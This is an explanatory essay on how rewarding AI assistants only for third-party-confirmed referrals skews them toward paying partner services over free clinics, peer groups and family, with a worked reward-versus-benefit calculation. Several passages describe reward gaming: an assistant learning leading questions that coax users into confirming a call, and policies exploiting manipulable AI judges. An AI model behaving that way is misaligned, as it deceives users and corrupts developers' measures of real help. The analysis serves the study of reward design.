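# How rewarding AI assistants only for confirmed referrals biases where they send people

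## What a confirmed-contact reward is and why a developer might choose it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT regularly advise people to take a problem to a doctor, crisis line, support group or relative. That advice is a *referral*, and the person or service recommended is the *destination*. A developer can train an assistant to make better referrals by scoring its conversations and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Under a *confirmed-contact reward*, the developer gives a positive score only after receiving evidence that the user reached the destination. The main attraction is that the score depends on something that happened outside the chat. But the destinations that can reliably send such evidence tend to be *partner services*, which have a data link or contract with the developer, and many of these are businesses. Free clinics, peer groups and families mostly send nothing.

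In an invented case, a woman who lost her job and health insurance four months ago asks an assistant what to do about feeling low. She sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, but she is in no immediate danger. A telehealth company that partners with the developer could give her a video appointment this week, at her own expense. A free clinic across town takes uninsured patients after a wait. A peer group for people with depression meets on Thursdays in a library. She has also mentioned a sister she used to call every Sunday. Any of these could be a sensible referral, and the best one depends on things she hasn't said yet, such as what she can afford and whether she and her sister still get on.

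### From advice to reward

In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces a response, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely when a similar message comes in. These adjustments change the *policy*, which is the assistant's tendency to choose each possible response. Before training, the policy might give the telehealth company, the clinic, the group and the sister a one-in-four chance each. Many small adjustments can shift those odds towards telehealth, even if nobody writes a rule favouring it.

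Confirmed-contact rewards may not need to change a model much to bias its referrals. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this kind of training often steers a model toward high-reward behaviour it could already produce. Researchers still dispute whether it also adds new abilities, but an assistant that can name a free clinic can already name a telehealth company, so training only has to shift probability from the clinic to the company.

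Suppose the assistant suggests the clinic to the woman. The *contact rate*, s, is the share of users given that referral who reach the clinic. If she goes and a nurse talks with her for half an hour and starts treatment, the *benefit*, v, is how much that contact helps her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The developer now has to find out that she went. The clinic has a paper sign-in sheet, a duty of confidentiality and no agreement with the developer, so it doesn't confirm her visit. The *confirmation rate*, written q, is the share of actual contacts for which the developer receives evidence, and for this clinic it is close to zero. Her visit is a *missing outcome*, a referral whose result the developer doesn't know. The scheme gives it a reward of 0, so the training algorithm treats it the same as a known failure.

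Had the assistant suggested the telehealth company, and had she booked and attended, the company's system could have returned a record with a code tying the appointment to the conversation. The reward would have been 1, and the next person with a similar message would have been slightly more likely to hear about telehealth. (The company might also pay the developer for the booking, which is a separate problem.)

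### The case for paying only on confirmation

A careful developer could still choose this scheme, because the obvious alternatives are easy to game.

The simplest alternative is to reward the advice itself, but an assistant could then earn the full reward by adding "please consider talking to a therapist" to every reply, including replies about recipes, without anyone getting help. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted in its coverage of OpenAI's mental health work that users can easily ignore such messages, and suggested proactively connecting people with someone who can help instead of only giving them a phone number. A reward for contact at least gives the developer a reason to care whether anyone acts on the advice. It could favour an assistant that explains what a first appointment involves, or finds out whether the user has a car before suggesting a clinic twenty miles away.

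Asking the user is better, though the assistant can influence the answer. If a "yes, I called" earns reward, training will favour whatever wording produces a yes, whether or not a call took place. "You did manage to get in touch, didn't you?" will earn more reward than a neutral question, because some people will agree out of politeness or to end the questions. A booking record from a third party is much harder for the assistant to influence.

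A developer might instead have a second AI model read the conversation and grade the referral. Tu and colleagues examine such judges as evaluation tools and find that changing the order of the options or the random seed can shift results by as much as the improvements researchers report. People can also manipulate them. Training makes this worse, since a policy trained for thousands of rounds against the same judge has thousands of chances to come across phrasing the judge overrates. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

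The second style is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become a leading method for improving models at mathematics and programming. A program runs the code or checks the answer, and the same output always gets the same score. Tu and colleagues recommend program-based checks over AI judges wherever such checks exist. A booking system's confirmation looks like such a check, because the record either exists or doesn't, and an auditor can trace each unit of reward back to an appointment.

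A developer might also choose this reward because even a well-matched referral doesn't help a user who never follows it. If the woman would have ignored the clinic's address but kept a video appointment, an assistant that leans toward telehealth has done her some good. A biased assistant whose users usually follow its referrals could therefore do more good than an unbiased one whose users rarely do, and anyone who objects to the confirmed-contact reward has to address that possibility.

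### What the score depends on

If each confirmed contact earns a reward of 1, the average reward for a referral is s × q, the contact rate times the confirmation rate. The average benefit to users is s × v, where v is the average benefit of a contact. Both depend on whether the user reaches the destination, but the reward also depends on whether the destination reports the contact, and it doesn't measure how much good the contact did.

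A hypothetical example shows how much average benefit and average reward can differ. Suppose 40% of users follow a referral to the free clinic and 20% follow one to the telehealth company, which many can't afford. Suppose also that both help equally when reached, with v at 0.7. The average benefit per referral is then 0.28 for the clinic and 0.14 for the telehealth company. If the developer receives confirmation of 5% of clinic visits and 95% of telehealth appointments, the average reward is 0.02 for the clinic and 0.19 for the telehealth company. A clinic referral therefore does twice as much good on average but earns about a tenth of the reward.

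This tilt arises because q differs between destinations, and a low q alone would not produce it. If every destination confirmed 5% of its contacts, training would be slow and noisy, but the reward would still rank destinations by contact rate. The objection therefore depends on how much confirmation rates differ among the destinations a given assistant can recommend.

Confirmed contact covers fewer cases than the checks used for mathematics and code. A unit test runs on every program the model writes, but a destination sends a confirmation only if it has the means and a reason to. The reward is therefore accurate for the confirmations that arrive and gives zero to everything else. Random scoring errors tend to average out over many conversations, but a clinic that sends no confirmations gets zero every time, and the policy learns from it.

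Crisis lines are a real example. According to OpenAI's help page about the lines that ChatGPT shows, calls are free and callers don't have to give a name. Both make it easier for a frightened person to call. But because callers can be anonymous, a line could count its calls accurately and still be unable to tell a developer which conversation led to which call.

Program-checked rewards have gone wrong in other ways too. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while the model's accuracy fell. Tu and colleagues describe what they call attempt inflation, in which models answer questions they would otherwise have declined. On one set of factual questions, the DeepSeek-V3 model left 480 unattempted, while its reinforcement-trained relative DeepSeek-R1 left 81, with only modest accuracy on the extra questions. Models trained to imitate worked examples showed similar drops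 in unattempted questions, so the reward is not the only cause. Referrals probably have a similar problem. A confirmed-contact reward gives the assistant no credit for rightly telling someone that a bad week after a breakup may not call for a professional, so the assistant has an incentive to refer people who don't need it.

### How close anyone is to doing this

Commercial responses already serve as training rewards. The clearest documented case comes from Meta, where Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' copy. They began with past ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a program that predicts how well a piece of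 text will perform. Then they adjusted the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

Here x is the input text, y is the rewrite and r is the predicted performance. The KL term measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π_ref. The weight β sets how strongly that movement is penalised, so the reward changes the model's behaviour less when β is large. The last term discourages long ads.

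The researchers tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, randomly assigning each one either AdLlama or an earlier model trained by imitation. Click-through rose by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

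Advertisers mostly want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues explain that they trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a usable signal. A developer who rewarded confirmed contact would likewise be replacing the outcome they care about with one they can measure in bulk. However, Facebook logs clicks for every ad, so AdLlama's reward had no equivalent of a free clinic whose successes go unseen. The experiment shows that a measured commercial response can change what a language model writes and what people then do, but it doesn't show the reporting bias. The researchers propose extending the method to customer support agents, with resolution rates or satisfaction scores as the reward.

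A confirmed-contact reward also requires destinations that can report back, and OpenAI has publicly come closest to building a set of them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it was considering how to build "a network of licensed professionals people could reach directly through ChatGPT" and warned that this would take time. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, also described the effort to Platformer as exploratory. In January 2026, the trade publication Behavioral Health Business reported that the tool had not been released. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published the following month, did not mention the network, and there was still no sign of a launch by late November.

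OpenAI instead launched an optional feature in May that lets an adult name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if automated systems and human reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. The alert leaves out the content of the chat, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes no step in which the friend or relative reports whether the two of them spoke. NPR (2026) learned from the chatbot itself that its support for users who haven't set up the feature includes urging them to reach a loved one or call 988, the American crisis line. A confirmed-contact reward would give little or no credit for either suggestion.

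OpenAI's published accounts also describe scoring the advice rather than what happens after it. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that independent clinicians and automated tests graded the model's replies, and estimates that replies falling short of OpenAI's standards became 65% to 80% less common across a range of mental health topics. For OpenAI's health product, more than 260 physicians rated over 600,000 outputs, and their feedback influenced when ChatGPT tells someone to see a specialist. The Russian-language report *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that OpenAI has published no data on what happened to patients afterwards.

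None of these accounts describes an assistant trained on completed referrals; AdLlama is the most similar documented system. This is only weak evidence that no such assistant exists, since companies seldom publish their full reward functions.

However, existing technology is close to what such a reward would need. Outside companies, including the travel service MakeMyTrip, already run apps inside ChatGPT that let users complete tasks without leaving the chat, according to Free Press Journal's *5 Free ChatGPT Plugins You Need To Try Today* (2026). ChatGPT's health section can also import medical records from some American hospital systems and from the primary-care company One Medical, and these could show that a visit took place. For now, OpenAI's rules limit that use. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that, according to the company, synced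 health data does not train its base models, although conversations that mention the data may help improve them if the user's settings allow it. A reward based on imported records would conflict with that policy, but one based on booking messages from a partner's app might not.

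## Listing the destinations and finding out which can confirm contact

To find out how much confirmation rates differ, a developer first has to list the destinations an assistant might recommend. The list should combine the assistant's current suggestions with those of a few nurses and social workers, who are shown some typical user messages and asked where they would send each person. If training has already pushed free clinics out of the assistant's answers, a list based on those answers alone will miss them.

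Destinations of the same type sometimes need separate rows. A hospital whose records users can import into ChatGPT will have a different confirmation rate from one whose records they can't import. A shelter that takes federal grants must follow rules that may not apply to a privately funded one.

For each row, the developer records who could confirm a contact, by what channel, at what cost and with what permission. Recording the exact event that triggers the confirmation message also helps, since a system that reports bookings will count people who never turned up. The developer can check partner systems by placing a few test bookings, but a test call to a helpline takes up a volunteer's time.

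The table below is a starting point for an assistant used in the United States. The last column gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| Destination | Who could confirm, and how | Main cost | Permission needed | Likely confirmation rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner telehealth company | The booking system sends a coded record after the appointment | Building the link; very little per visit | The patient's authorisation, which the company can request at booking | High |
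| Clinic with electronic records | Staff, through a referral platform; or the user, by importing records | Connecting to each records system | The patient's written authorisation, or the user's own choice to share | Anywhere from near zero to high, depending on the link |
| Free clinic | A receptionist or volunteer, by phone or referral platform | Staff time for every referral | Usually the patient's written authorisation | Near zero without extra funding |
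| Helpline | The line's phone system, if it could trace calls to conversations | New software and the loss of anonymity | The caller's consent and the line's agreement | Near zero |
| Peer group or twelve-step meeting | An organiser, if there is one | Volunteer time and members' trust | The member's consent and the group's agreement | Near zero |
| Domestic violence shelter | A caseworker holding a signed release | Time to explain and record the release; a possible safety risk | A written, informed, time-limited release | Near zero |
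| Addiction treatment programme | Staff holding a signed consent form | Handling consent, expiry and withdrawal | Written consent that identifies the recipient and the purpose | Low |
| Family and friends | The friend or relative, by message or button | An intrusive request to a private person | The agreement of both people | Near zero unless the developer builds a feature for it |

Users themselves could confirm contact with any of these destinations, but that requires asking them, and surveys have their own problems.

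### A booking and a phone number in the same app

One product can send people to destinations in two rows of the table. Brightn (2026), an American company, announced in August that users of its AI journaling app can schedule and pay for a session with a licensed therapist from OpenLoop, a telehealth company, without leaving the app. When the app detects signs of acute distress, it directs users to the 988 crisis line, a text line and local resources.

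A therapy session therefore leaves a record of the booking and payment, and OpenLoop would know whether the patient attended. A call to 988 happens outside the app. The app could log a tap on the number, but a tap shows only that the phone opened its dialler. The user might hang up before anyone answers, or might call later from a friend's phone, and the log would miss that call.

Brightn does not describe any training on bookings, and the example shows only what such an app can observe. Brightn also mentions in its announcement that its board chair was an early investor in OpenLoop, so a developer's table should include ownership ties as well as contracts.

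### Why community organisations don't report back

Free clinics and charities could in principle report through a referral platform, software that lets one organisation send a client to another electronically and the second record what happened. Health systems like these platforms because they want to know whether patients received help, but the receiving organisations have to do much of the work.

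*If you build it, they may not come* (Fichtenberg, Cartier and colleagues, 2024) examines NowPow, a platform used in Trenton, New Jersey, a city of 84,000 people. A local non-profit paid for the platform so that organisations could use it for free, and gave 513 people at 55 organisations access and training. Four years after the launch, only 37 people at 14 organisations were using it. Over the whole period, users searched the directory about 240 times a month and shared a listing with a client about as often, but they sent only eight electronic referrals a month. A shared listing is much like an assistant's advice to try a free clinic, because the client may well go but nobody records the visit.

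Most organisations saw little need for the NowPow platform. Staff had lists of places they trusted and could phone them. Many already had to enter client data into another system, often as a condition of their funding, so using NowPow meant entering it twice. One manager described staff setting aside whole days to update a homelessness database. Staff turnover was high, and at one organisation the average age was around 70. The pandemic also shut down some programmes just as their staff had learned the software.

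Other objections concerned the clients. Some workers preferred to phone ahead for a person in crisis because they could get an answer on the spot. Some worried about privacy, and others wanted clients to make the call themselves to build confidence. A low confirmation rate can therefore come from careful practice. A caseworker who phones the food bank with the client beside her has probably made a better referral than one who clicks a button, even though her call leaves no record.

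Fichtenberg and colleagues then tried four remedies: monthly reports on each organisation's use, a central hub to handle referrals for others, tailored training and an email campaign. None produced a statistically significant rise in logins. Only about three in ten recipients opened the monthly reports, and none of the three organisations offered the hub used it successfully.

Use of NowPow jumped when a programme offering prescriptions for fresh produce accepted clients only through the platform. Organisations running similar platforms elsewhere also reported the most use where there was a clear purpose, for example where charities were paid for services and received the referrals for them through the platform. General grants worked less well. One site offered $30,000 over two years towards the cost of learning the tool, with little effect. Organisations seem to report back when doing so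 is tied to something they or their clients need. A telehealth company that earns its fee from bookings therefore has a constant reason to report back, which a free clinic with a full waiting room rarely has.

Cost is another obstacle. In SIREN's *Webinar* (2023), a question-and-answer record from a research network at the University of California, San Francisco, the Trenton team estimated that the platform cost about $250,000 a year to run, including staff time. Over roughly four years it carried 649 referrals, of which organisations marked 378 successful, 216 unsuccessful and 55 neutral. The whole cost divided by those referrals is about $1,500 each. This overstates the cost of a referral, because most people used the platform as a directory, but it suggests how expensive a confirmation from a small charity can be. The team also never found a way to share data from patients' health records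 with organisations not covered by HIPAA, the main American health privacy law.

Trenton is one small city, and the people making referrals there were staff, not users of an AI assistant. A developer could also ask for much less than a full platform, such as a receptionist's yes-or-no reply to a text message. This would avoid the training and most of the double entry, but it would still take staff time and wouldn't address privacy.

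### When a confirmation doesn't mean help

Even when organisations respond, a developer has to check what the response means. Researchers in North Carolina examined this on NCCARE360, a statewide platform that hospital staff used to refer patients for help with food, housing, utilities and income. They analysed 83,365 managed cases from 115,316 referrals across 26 counties, over two five-month periods, October 2020 to March 2021 and October 2021 to March 2022.

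The platform's usual measure of success was the share of cases marked closed, but staff could close a case whether or not the patient had received anything. The researchers therefore calculated a second rate, counting only cases that closed because the patient got real help and excluding vague outcomes such as general information or a list of resources.

In the first period, millions of dollars in federal money supported community organisations' use of the platform and paid for a coordinated network of those organisations and community health workers. The second period had no such network, no requirement to use the platform and no funding for services except emergency food.

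| Measure | October 2020 to March 2021 | October 2021 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases marked closed | 99% | 93% |
| Cases in which the patient received real help | 65% | 38% |
| Food cases in which the patient received real help | 76% | 71% |

The closure rate fell by six percentage points, while the rate of real help fell by 27 points. A developer who accepted "closed" as confirmation would have thought the platform was working almost as well as before, when most patients were getting nothing useful from it.

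The food figures are the best evidence that funding made the difference, since food was the only area that kept its funding and its rate barely changed, but they don't prove it. The first period covered 46,240 patients and the second only 9,529, so the patients and their needs may have differed in other ways. The researchers also took their figures from a live dashboard whose contents change. Both rates are shares of managed cases, so they exclude referrals that never became cases.

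People can also get real help without their health improving. Bolen, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a bidirectional clinic to community social care referral program*, followed 1,224 patients whom six clinics referred to 211, a phone service that connects people with local resources. The service, which reported back to the clinics electronically, reached 461 of the patients (38%). Of those, 400 had at least one need resolved or on the way to being resolved, which is 87% of the people reached but only a third of the people referred. Blood pressure control improved at the referring clinics but improved more at comparison clinics without the programme. The clinics weren't randomly assigned, so the programme may still have helped, but its confirmations are poor evidence of a health benefit.

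The North Carolina closures are not reliable evidence of contact, and Bolen and colleagues' results show that the benefit of a real contact, v, can still be uncertain. A developer can fix the first problem by accepting only messages that record a service received, but needs separate evidence about each destination to address the second.

### Anonymity and confidentiality law

Some destinations, such as crisis lines that take anonymous calls, could build a reporting system but have good reasons not to. Twelve-step groups like Alcoholics Anonymous treat anonymity as a founding principle, and a meeting that keeps no attendance list has no record that could confirm a referral. Better software would not raise confirmation rates for either unless they gave up the anonymity their users rely on.

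American law adds a barrier for domestic violence services. *General Provisions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets rules for organisations that receive grants from the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women. They may not disclose identifying or individual information about anyone who seeks their services, even in encoded, encrypted or hashed form (hashing turns a name or number into a scrambled code). Developers usually protect privacy by replacing the user's name with a code that links the appointment to the conversation, but the regulation prohibits this unless the user has signed a release. It covers services "requested, utilized, or denied", so a shelter also can't tell a developer that it had to turn someone away.

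A victim can sign a release, but it must be written, informed and limited to a reasonable period. Staff must discuss with her why someone wants the information, who would see it and what it would include, and then record what they agreed. They can't use a blanket release or make her signature a condition of service. Ticking a box to accept an AI company's terms of use doesn't meet these requirements.

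Many shelters draw on other federal money, but that rarely frees them from such rules. Victim Rights Law Center's *VAWA, VOCA, and FVPSA Confidentiality Laws* (2022) finds the confidentiality provisions of three funding laws similar but not identical. All three bar the release of identifying information without written consent unless a statute or court compels it. According to *HUD Continuum of Care and Emergency Service Grant Monitoring*, a guide for victim services, organisations may provide aggregate figures for reporting and evaluation as long as nobody can identify a person from them. A shelter could presumably publish that 40 people arrived in March, but the developer still wouldn't know which conversations led to those arrivals.

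These rules also help protect a woman whose partner reads her phone. If her chat history includes a message thanking her for attending an intake appointment, he could learn where she has gone. A reward designer could easily overlook this danger.

Addiction treatment has its own federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. According to eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, it covers people, units and organisations that present themselves as providing addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral and receive some federal assistance. Medicare participation and tax-exempt status both count as assistance, so the regulation covers most charities that offer treatment.

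These rules restrict confirming that someone is a patient. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a facility publicly known to treat only addiction may acknowledge that a particular patient is there only with the patient's written consent or a court order. The restriction applies even if the person asking already has the information, so the facility can't confirm contact just because the developer's assistant made the referral. Staff must also word a refusal so that it doesn't reveal that the person is a patient. They may give the developer a copy of the regulations, but they may not say that the regulations protect that person's records.

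General hospitals have slightly more freedom, because they may acknowledge that someone is present if doing so doesn't reveal an addiction. A developer could therefore see a higher confirmation rate from a hospital than from a specialist addiction clinic that treats the same patients equally well.

Written consent can be electronic, which makes confirmation feasible. The form must give the patient's name, what the programme will disclose, who will receive it, each purpose, an expiry date or event, and the right to withdraw. The developer would also need to state that it wants the record for training. Under the notice sent with such records, which appears in the eCFR, a general authorisation to release medical information isn't enough for further use. Even a valid consent form allows the programme to share the record but doesn't oblige it to, and a busy clinic may decide that helping to train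 a chatbot isn't worth the paperwork.

A telehealth company also has confidentiality duties, but it can ask for authorisation on its booking screen, where patients are already filling in forms, and it has a commercial reason to do so. A shelter has to ask during a careful conversation with someone who may have fled home that morning. This part of the difference in q comes from the law and the user's circumstances, so it doesn't indicate how well either service helps people.

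### How Trusted Contact makes some informal help visible

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature shows that a developer can see part of the help available to a user from relatives and friends. The user names an adult whom ChatGPT may alert if there is a serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that person has one week to accept the invitation, and OpenAI may record whether they accept it, decline it or let it expire. If they accept, the company can then know that the user has at least one person who has agreed to be called on.

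If the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

The record of an alert proves only that reviewers were worried and that OpenAI sent a message, not that the friend read it, tried to call or got through, or that the call helped. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts who can't reach the person to try another method, ask someone else the person trusts to check on them, or call the emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

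An alert also differs from a completed referral. In the best case, the user reads ChatGPT's suggestion and calls her sister. If the call reassures everyone and reviewers send no alert, OpenAI has no record of the contact. Rewarding ChatGPT for alerts would therefore reward cases serious enough to need intervention, but not successes like this one.

OpenAI could add a button for the contact to press after speaking to the user. This would raise the confirmation rate for one kind of informal help, but it would mean asking a worried relative to report to a technology company on someone who may be suicidal. It would also go beyond what OpenAI has told contacts. According to the feature's help page, OpenAI uses a non-user's contact details and invitation status only to run the feature, deliver alerts and keep it secure, and training isn't one of the listed uses.

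The feature covers few of the situations in which an assistant might suggest calling a relative. Each account can have only one contact, and alerts concern suicide, so the woman in the earlier example, who is low but in no danger, would never trigger one. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a prompt about the feature, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, explained that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. The informal help that becomes visible will therefore mostly be help given to people who already have someone they're willing to name.

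### Whether confirmable services are simply better

A developer might reply, with some justification, that the services able to report back are also the ones worth recommending. According to Brightn, for example, OpenLoop is accredited by a national health care body and checks its clinicians' credentials at the source. A patient harmed by a licensed therapist can complain to a licensing board, but if a peer group's leader tells members to stop their medication, they may have nobody to complain to. A relative may be part of the patient's problem. Lockman also pointed out that a mental health professional is trained to work out which people a patient should turn to, which a chatbot can't replicate.

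But licensing is not closely related to the ability to confirm contact. Nurses need a licence whether they work at a free clinic or a telehealth company. A specialist addiction programme may have excellent, accountable staff but a legal duty not to confirm who has contacted it. Meanwhile, an unlicensed life coach with good booking software could confirm almost every appointment. If the developer cares about accountability, checking licences would be better than relying on confirmations.

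Help from places that cannot confirm contact also has substantial benefits in some areas. *Efficacy of peer support interventions for depression* (Pfeiffer et al., 2011) pooled seven randomised trials with 869 participants and found that peer support reduced symptoms more than usual care did, by 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.98). Researchers usually call this a medium effect. Across seven other trials, with 301 participants, it found no significant difference between peer support and group cognitive behavioural therapy. Those trials were small, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for peer support to a moderate one for therapy. The trials tested organised programmes, and a Thursday meeting in a library may be better or worse.

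The evidence is stronger for alcohol problems. *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020) is a Cochrane review of 27 studies. Much of this research concerns twelve-step facilitation, in which a professional follows a manual to encourage patients to attend AA and take part. In two randomised studies with 1,936 participants, this made continuous abstinence after a year 21% more likely than other established treatments did (confidence interval 3% to 42%). This is especially relevant here because the treatment is, in effect, a well-made referral to a group that doesn't confirm contact. However, it depended on a trained person delivering it over several sessions, so the same effect can't be expected from a chatbot that only mentions AA.

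Evidence on family and friends is broader but less direct. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies of more than 300,000 people and found that those with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving the follow-up period. The studies were observational, so some of the difference may arise because healthy people find it easier to keep friends. The result also doesn't show the effect of a single phone call. Lockman told NPR that human connection is a major protective factor against suicide, but that she would want research on Trusted Contact itself before believing it saves lives.

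A single effect size for free clinics would mean little. One may offer a doctor on Tuesday evenings and another a full psychiatric service, so it makes more sense to look at what a given clinic provides. If it prescribes the same antidepressant as the telehealth company, the drug should work equally well, and the difference will come from waiting times, follow-up and cost. A free clinic that the woman without insurance can keep attending may do her more good than a video appointment she can afford once. But if someone needs medication this week and the clinic has a six-week wait, the telehealth company could be the better choice despite its price.

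The evidence undercuts the assumption that q can stand in for v, but it doesn't support a general preference for informal or free help. Someone with psychosis probably needs a clinician, and the depression trials would be a poor reason to send them to a peer group. A developer who values licensing can give it its own column and count it in favour of any licensed service, free or paid, along with how soon the user could be seen and whether they could afford to go back.

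## Calculating how far the reward shifts referrals

A developer can use rough values of s, v and q for each destination to estimate, before training, how far a confirmed-contact reward will shift referrals and whether users will gain or lose. The estimate also depends on how strongly training holds the assistant to its original behaviour.

### From rewards to referral shares

Write d for a destination. As before, the average reward for a referral to d is

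r(d) = s(d) × q(d)

and the average benefit is s(d) × v(d).

With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one in AdLlama's training, the algorithm searches for the policy π that gives the highest value of

Σ π(d) · r(d) − β · Σ π(d) · log(π(d) / π0(d))

Here π0(d) is the share of referrals that went to d before training, and π(d) is the share under the new policy. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL term, again weighted by β.

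To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny share of referrals from one destination to another. At the optimum no such move can raise the total, so r(d) − β · log(π(d)/π0(d)) must have the same value for every destination. Solving for the new shares gives

π*(d) ∝ π0(d) · exp(r(d)/β)

π* is the trained policy, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each destination's share is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all destinations, which makes the shares add up to 1.

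For any two destinations a and b, training multiplies the odds of choosing a over b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Small differences in reward can therefore produce large differences in referrals when β is small.

The formula assumes that training runs to completion on accurate average rewards, and that all replies recommending the same destination earn the same average reward. Real training runs stop early, combine several rewards and produce replies that name two or three places at once, so the result is best treated as a rough estimate of the direction and size of the shift in referrals.

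### Four destinations, worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. The assistant starts by sending a quarter of users to each destination, and β is 0.1.

| Destination | s | v | q | Average reward (s × q) | Average benefit (s × v) | exp(r/β) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner service | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.150 | 17.29 | 83% |
| Free clinic | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.280 | 1.49 | 7% |
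| Peer group | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.175 | 1.07 | 5% |
| Family | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 5% |

The partner's average reward is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. Dividing by β gives 2.85, and exp(2.85) is 17.29. The four values in that column add up to 20.85. The equal starting shares cancel out, so the partner, which has the lowest average benefit of the four destinations, gets a new share of 17.29 / 20.85, or 83%.

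Before training, confirmed contacts make up (0.285 + 0.040 + 0.007 + 0) / 4 = 8% of referrals. Weighting the same rewards by the new shares gives 24%, so the developer's main measure of success almost triples.

Actual contacts fall from (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.60) / 4 = 41% of referrals to 0.83 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 32%. Out of every hundred users, nine fewer reach anybody. With the same weighting, the benefit falls from 0.219 to 0.166, or by about a quarter.

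Suggesting a relative carries no penalty and always scores 0. But the average referral's score rises from 0.083 at the start of training to 0.24 by the end, so family referrals fall further below the average as training goes on. The clinic's score of 0.04 is also below average from the start.

### When the bias is small, absent or harmless

The next table changes one thing at a time. Where a row doesn't mention β, it is still 0.1.

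| Change to the example | Partner | Clinic | Peer group | Family | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.219 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 0.214 |
| β = 0.3 | 45% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 0.201 |
| β = 0.1 (as above) | 83% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 0.166 |
| β = 0.05 | 99% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0.151 |
| Partner confirms only 10% of contacts | 27% | 30% | 22% | 20% | 0.219 |
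| Clinic confirms 50% of contacts | 65% | 28% | 4% | 4% | 0.191 |
| All four confirm 50% of contacts | 12% | 20% | 15% | 53% | 0.243 |

A large β keeps the bias small by limiting every change from training, including any improvement the developer wanted. Its effect also depends on the scale of the reward. Raising the reward per confirmed contact from 1 to 10 has the same effect as cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01, so a developer can't reuse a "safe" β from a project that scores conversations differently.

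The partner's share can grow substantially even if it starts small. If the partner received only 5% of referrals at first, with the rest split evenly among the others, training at β = 0.1 would raise its share to 43%.

When all four destinations confirm half their contacts, average benefit rises above its starting level. But family gets most of the referrals because users reach relatives most often, even though a clinic referral does slightly more good. This error comes from leaving v out of the reward, and equal confirmation rates can't remove it.

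Better reporting from a single destination helps only partly. Raising the clinic's confirmation rate from 10% to 50% shifts referrals to it from the partner, but also a few from the peer group and the family, which still report almost nothing. For a clinic referral to earn as much reward as a partner referral, the clinic would need to confirm 71% of its visits (0.285 / 0.40).

A quick way to check whether the reward favors more beneficial destinations is to compute the covariance of the reward and benefit columns, weighted by the starting shares. It is positive if destinations with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average benefits. For weak training (large β), the change in average benefit is roughly this covariance divided by β. In the example the covariance is −0.0044, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.0044 at β = 1, while the full calculation gives a loss of 0.0047. Getting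 believable values of v takes much longer than this arithmetic.

Training on this reward can also raise users' average benefit. Suppose the user has good insurance and needs a prescription this week, so that the partner's contact rate is 0.60 and its benefit is 0.70, with the other figures unchanged. The most confirmable service is now also the best, so the confirmation rates still bias the reward, but in favour of the right service. After training, the assistant sends 99% of these users to the partner, and their average benefit rises from 0.286 to 0.418.

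This favourable case can hide the harmful one. The formula applies separately to each type of message, and the same reward trains the assistant to send both the insured user and the uninsured user from the first example to the partner. If the two groups are the same size, the uninsured group loses a quarter of its benefit, but average benefit across everyone rises from 0.253 to 0.292, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would call the training a success.

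### Scoring an unknown outcome as zero

Because the scheme scores missing outcomes as failures, the size of the error depends on how many of them were really contacts. The chance that an unconfirmed referral in fact succeeded is

s(1 − q) / (1 − s × q)

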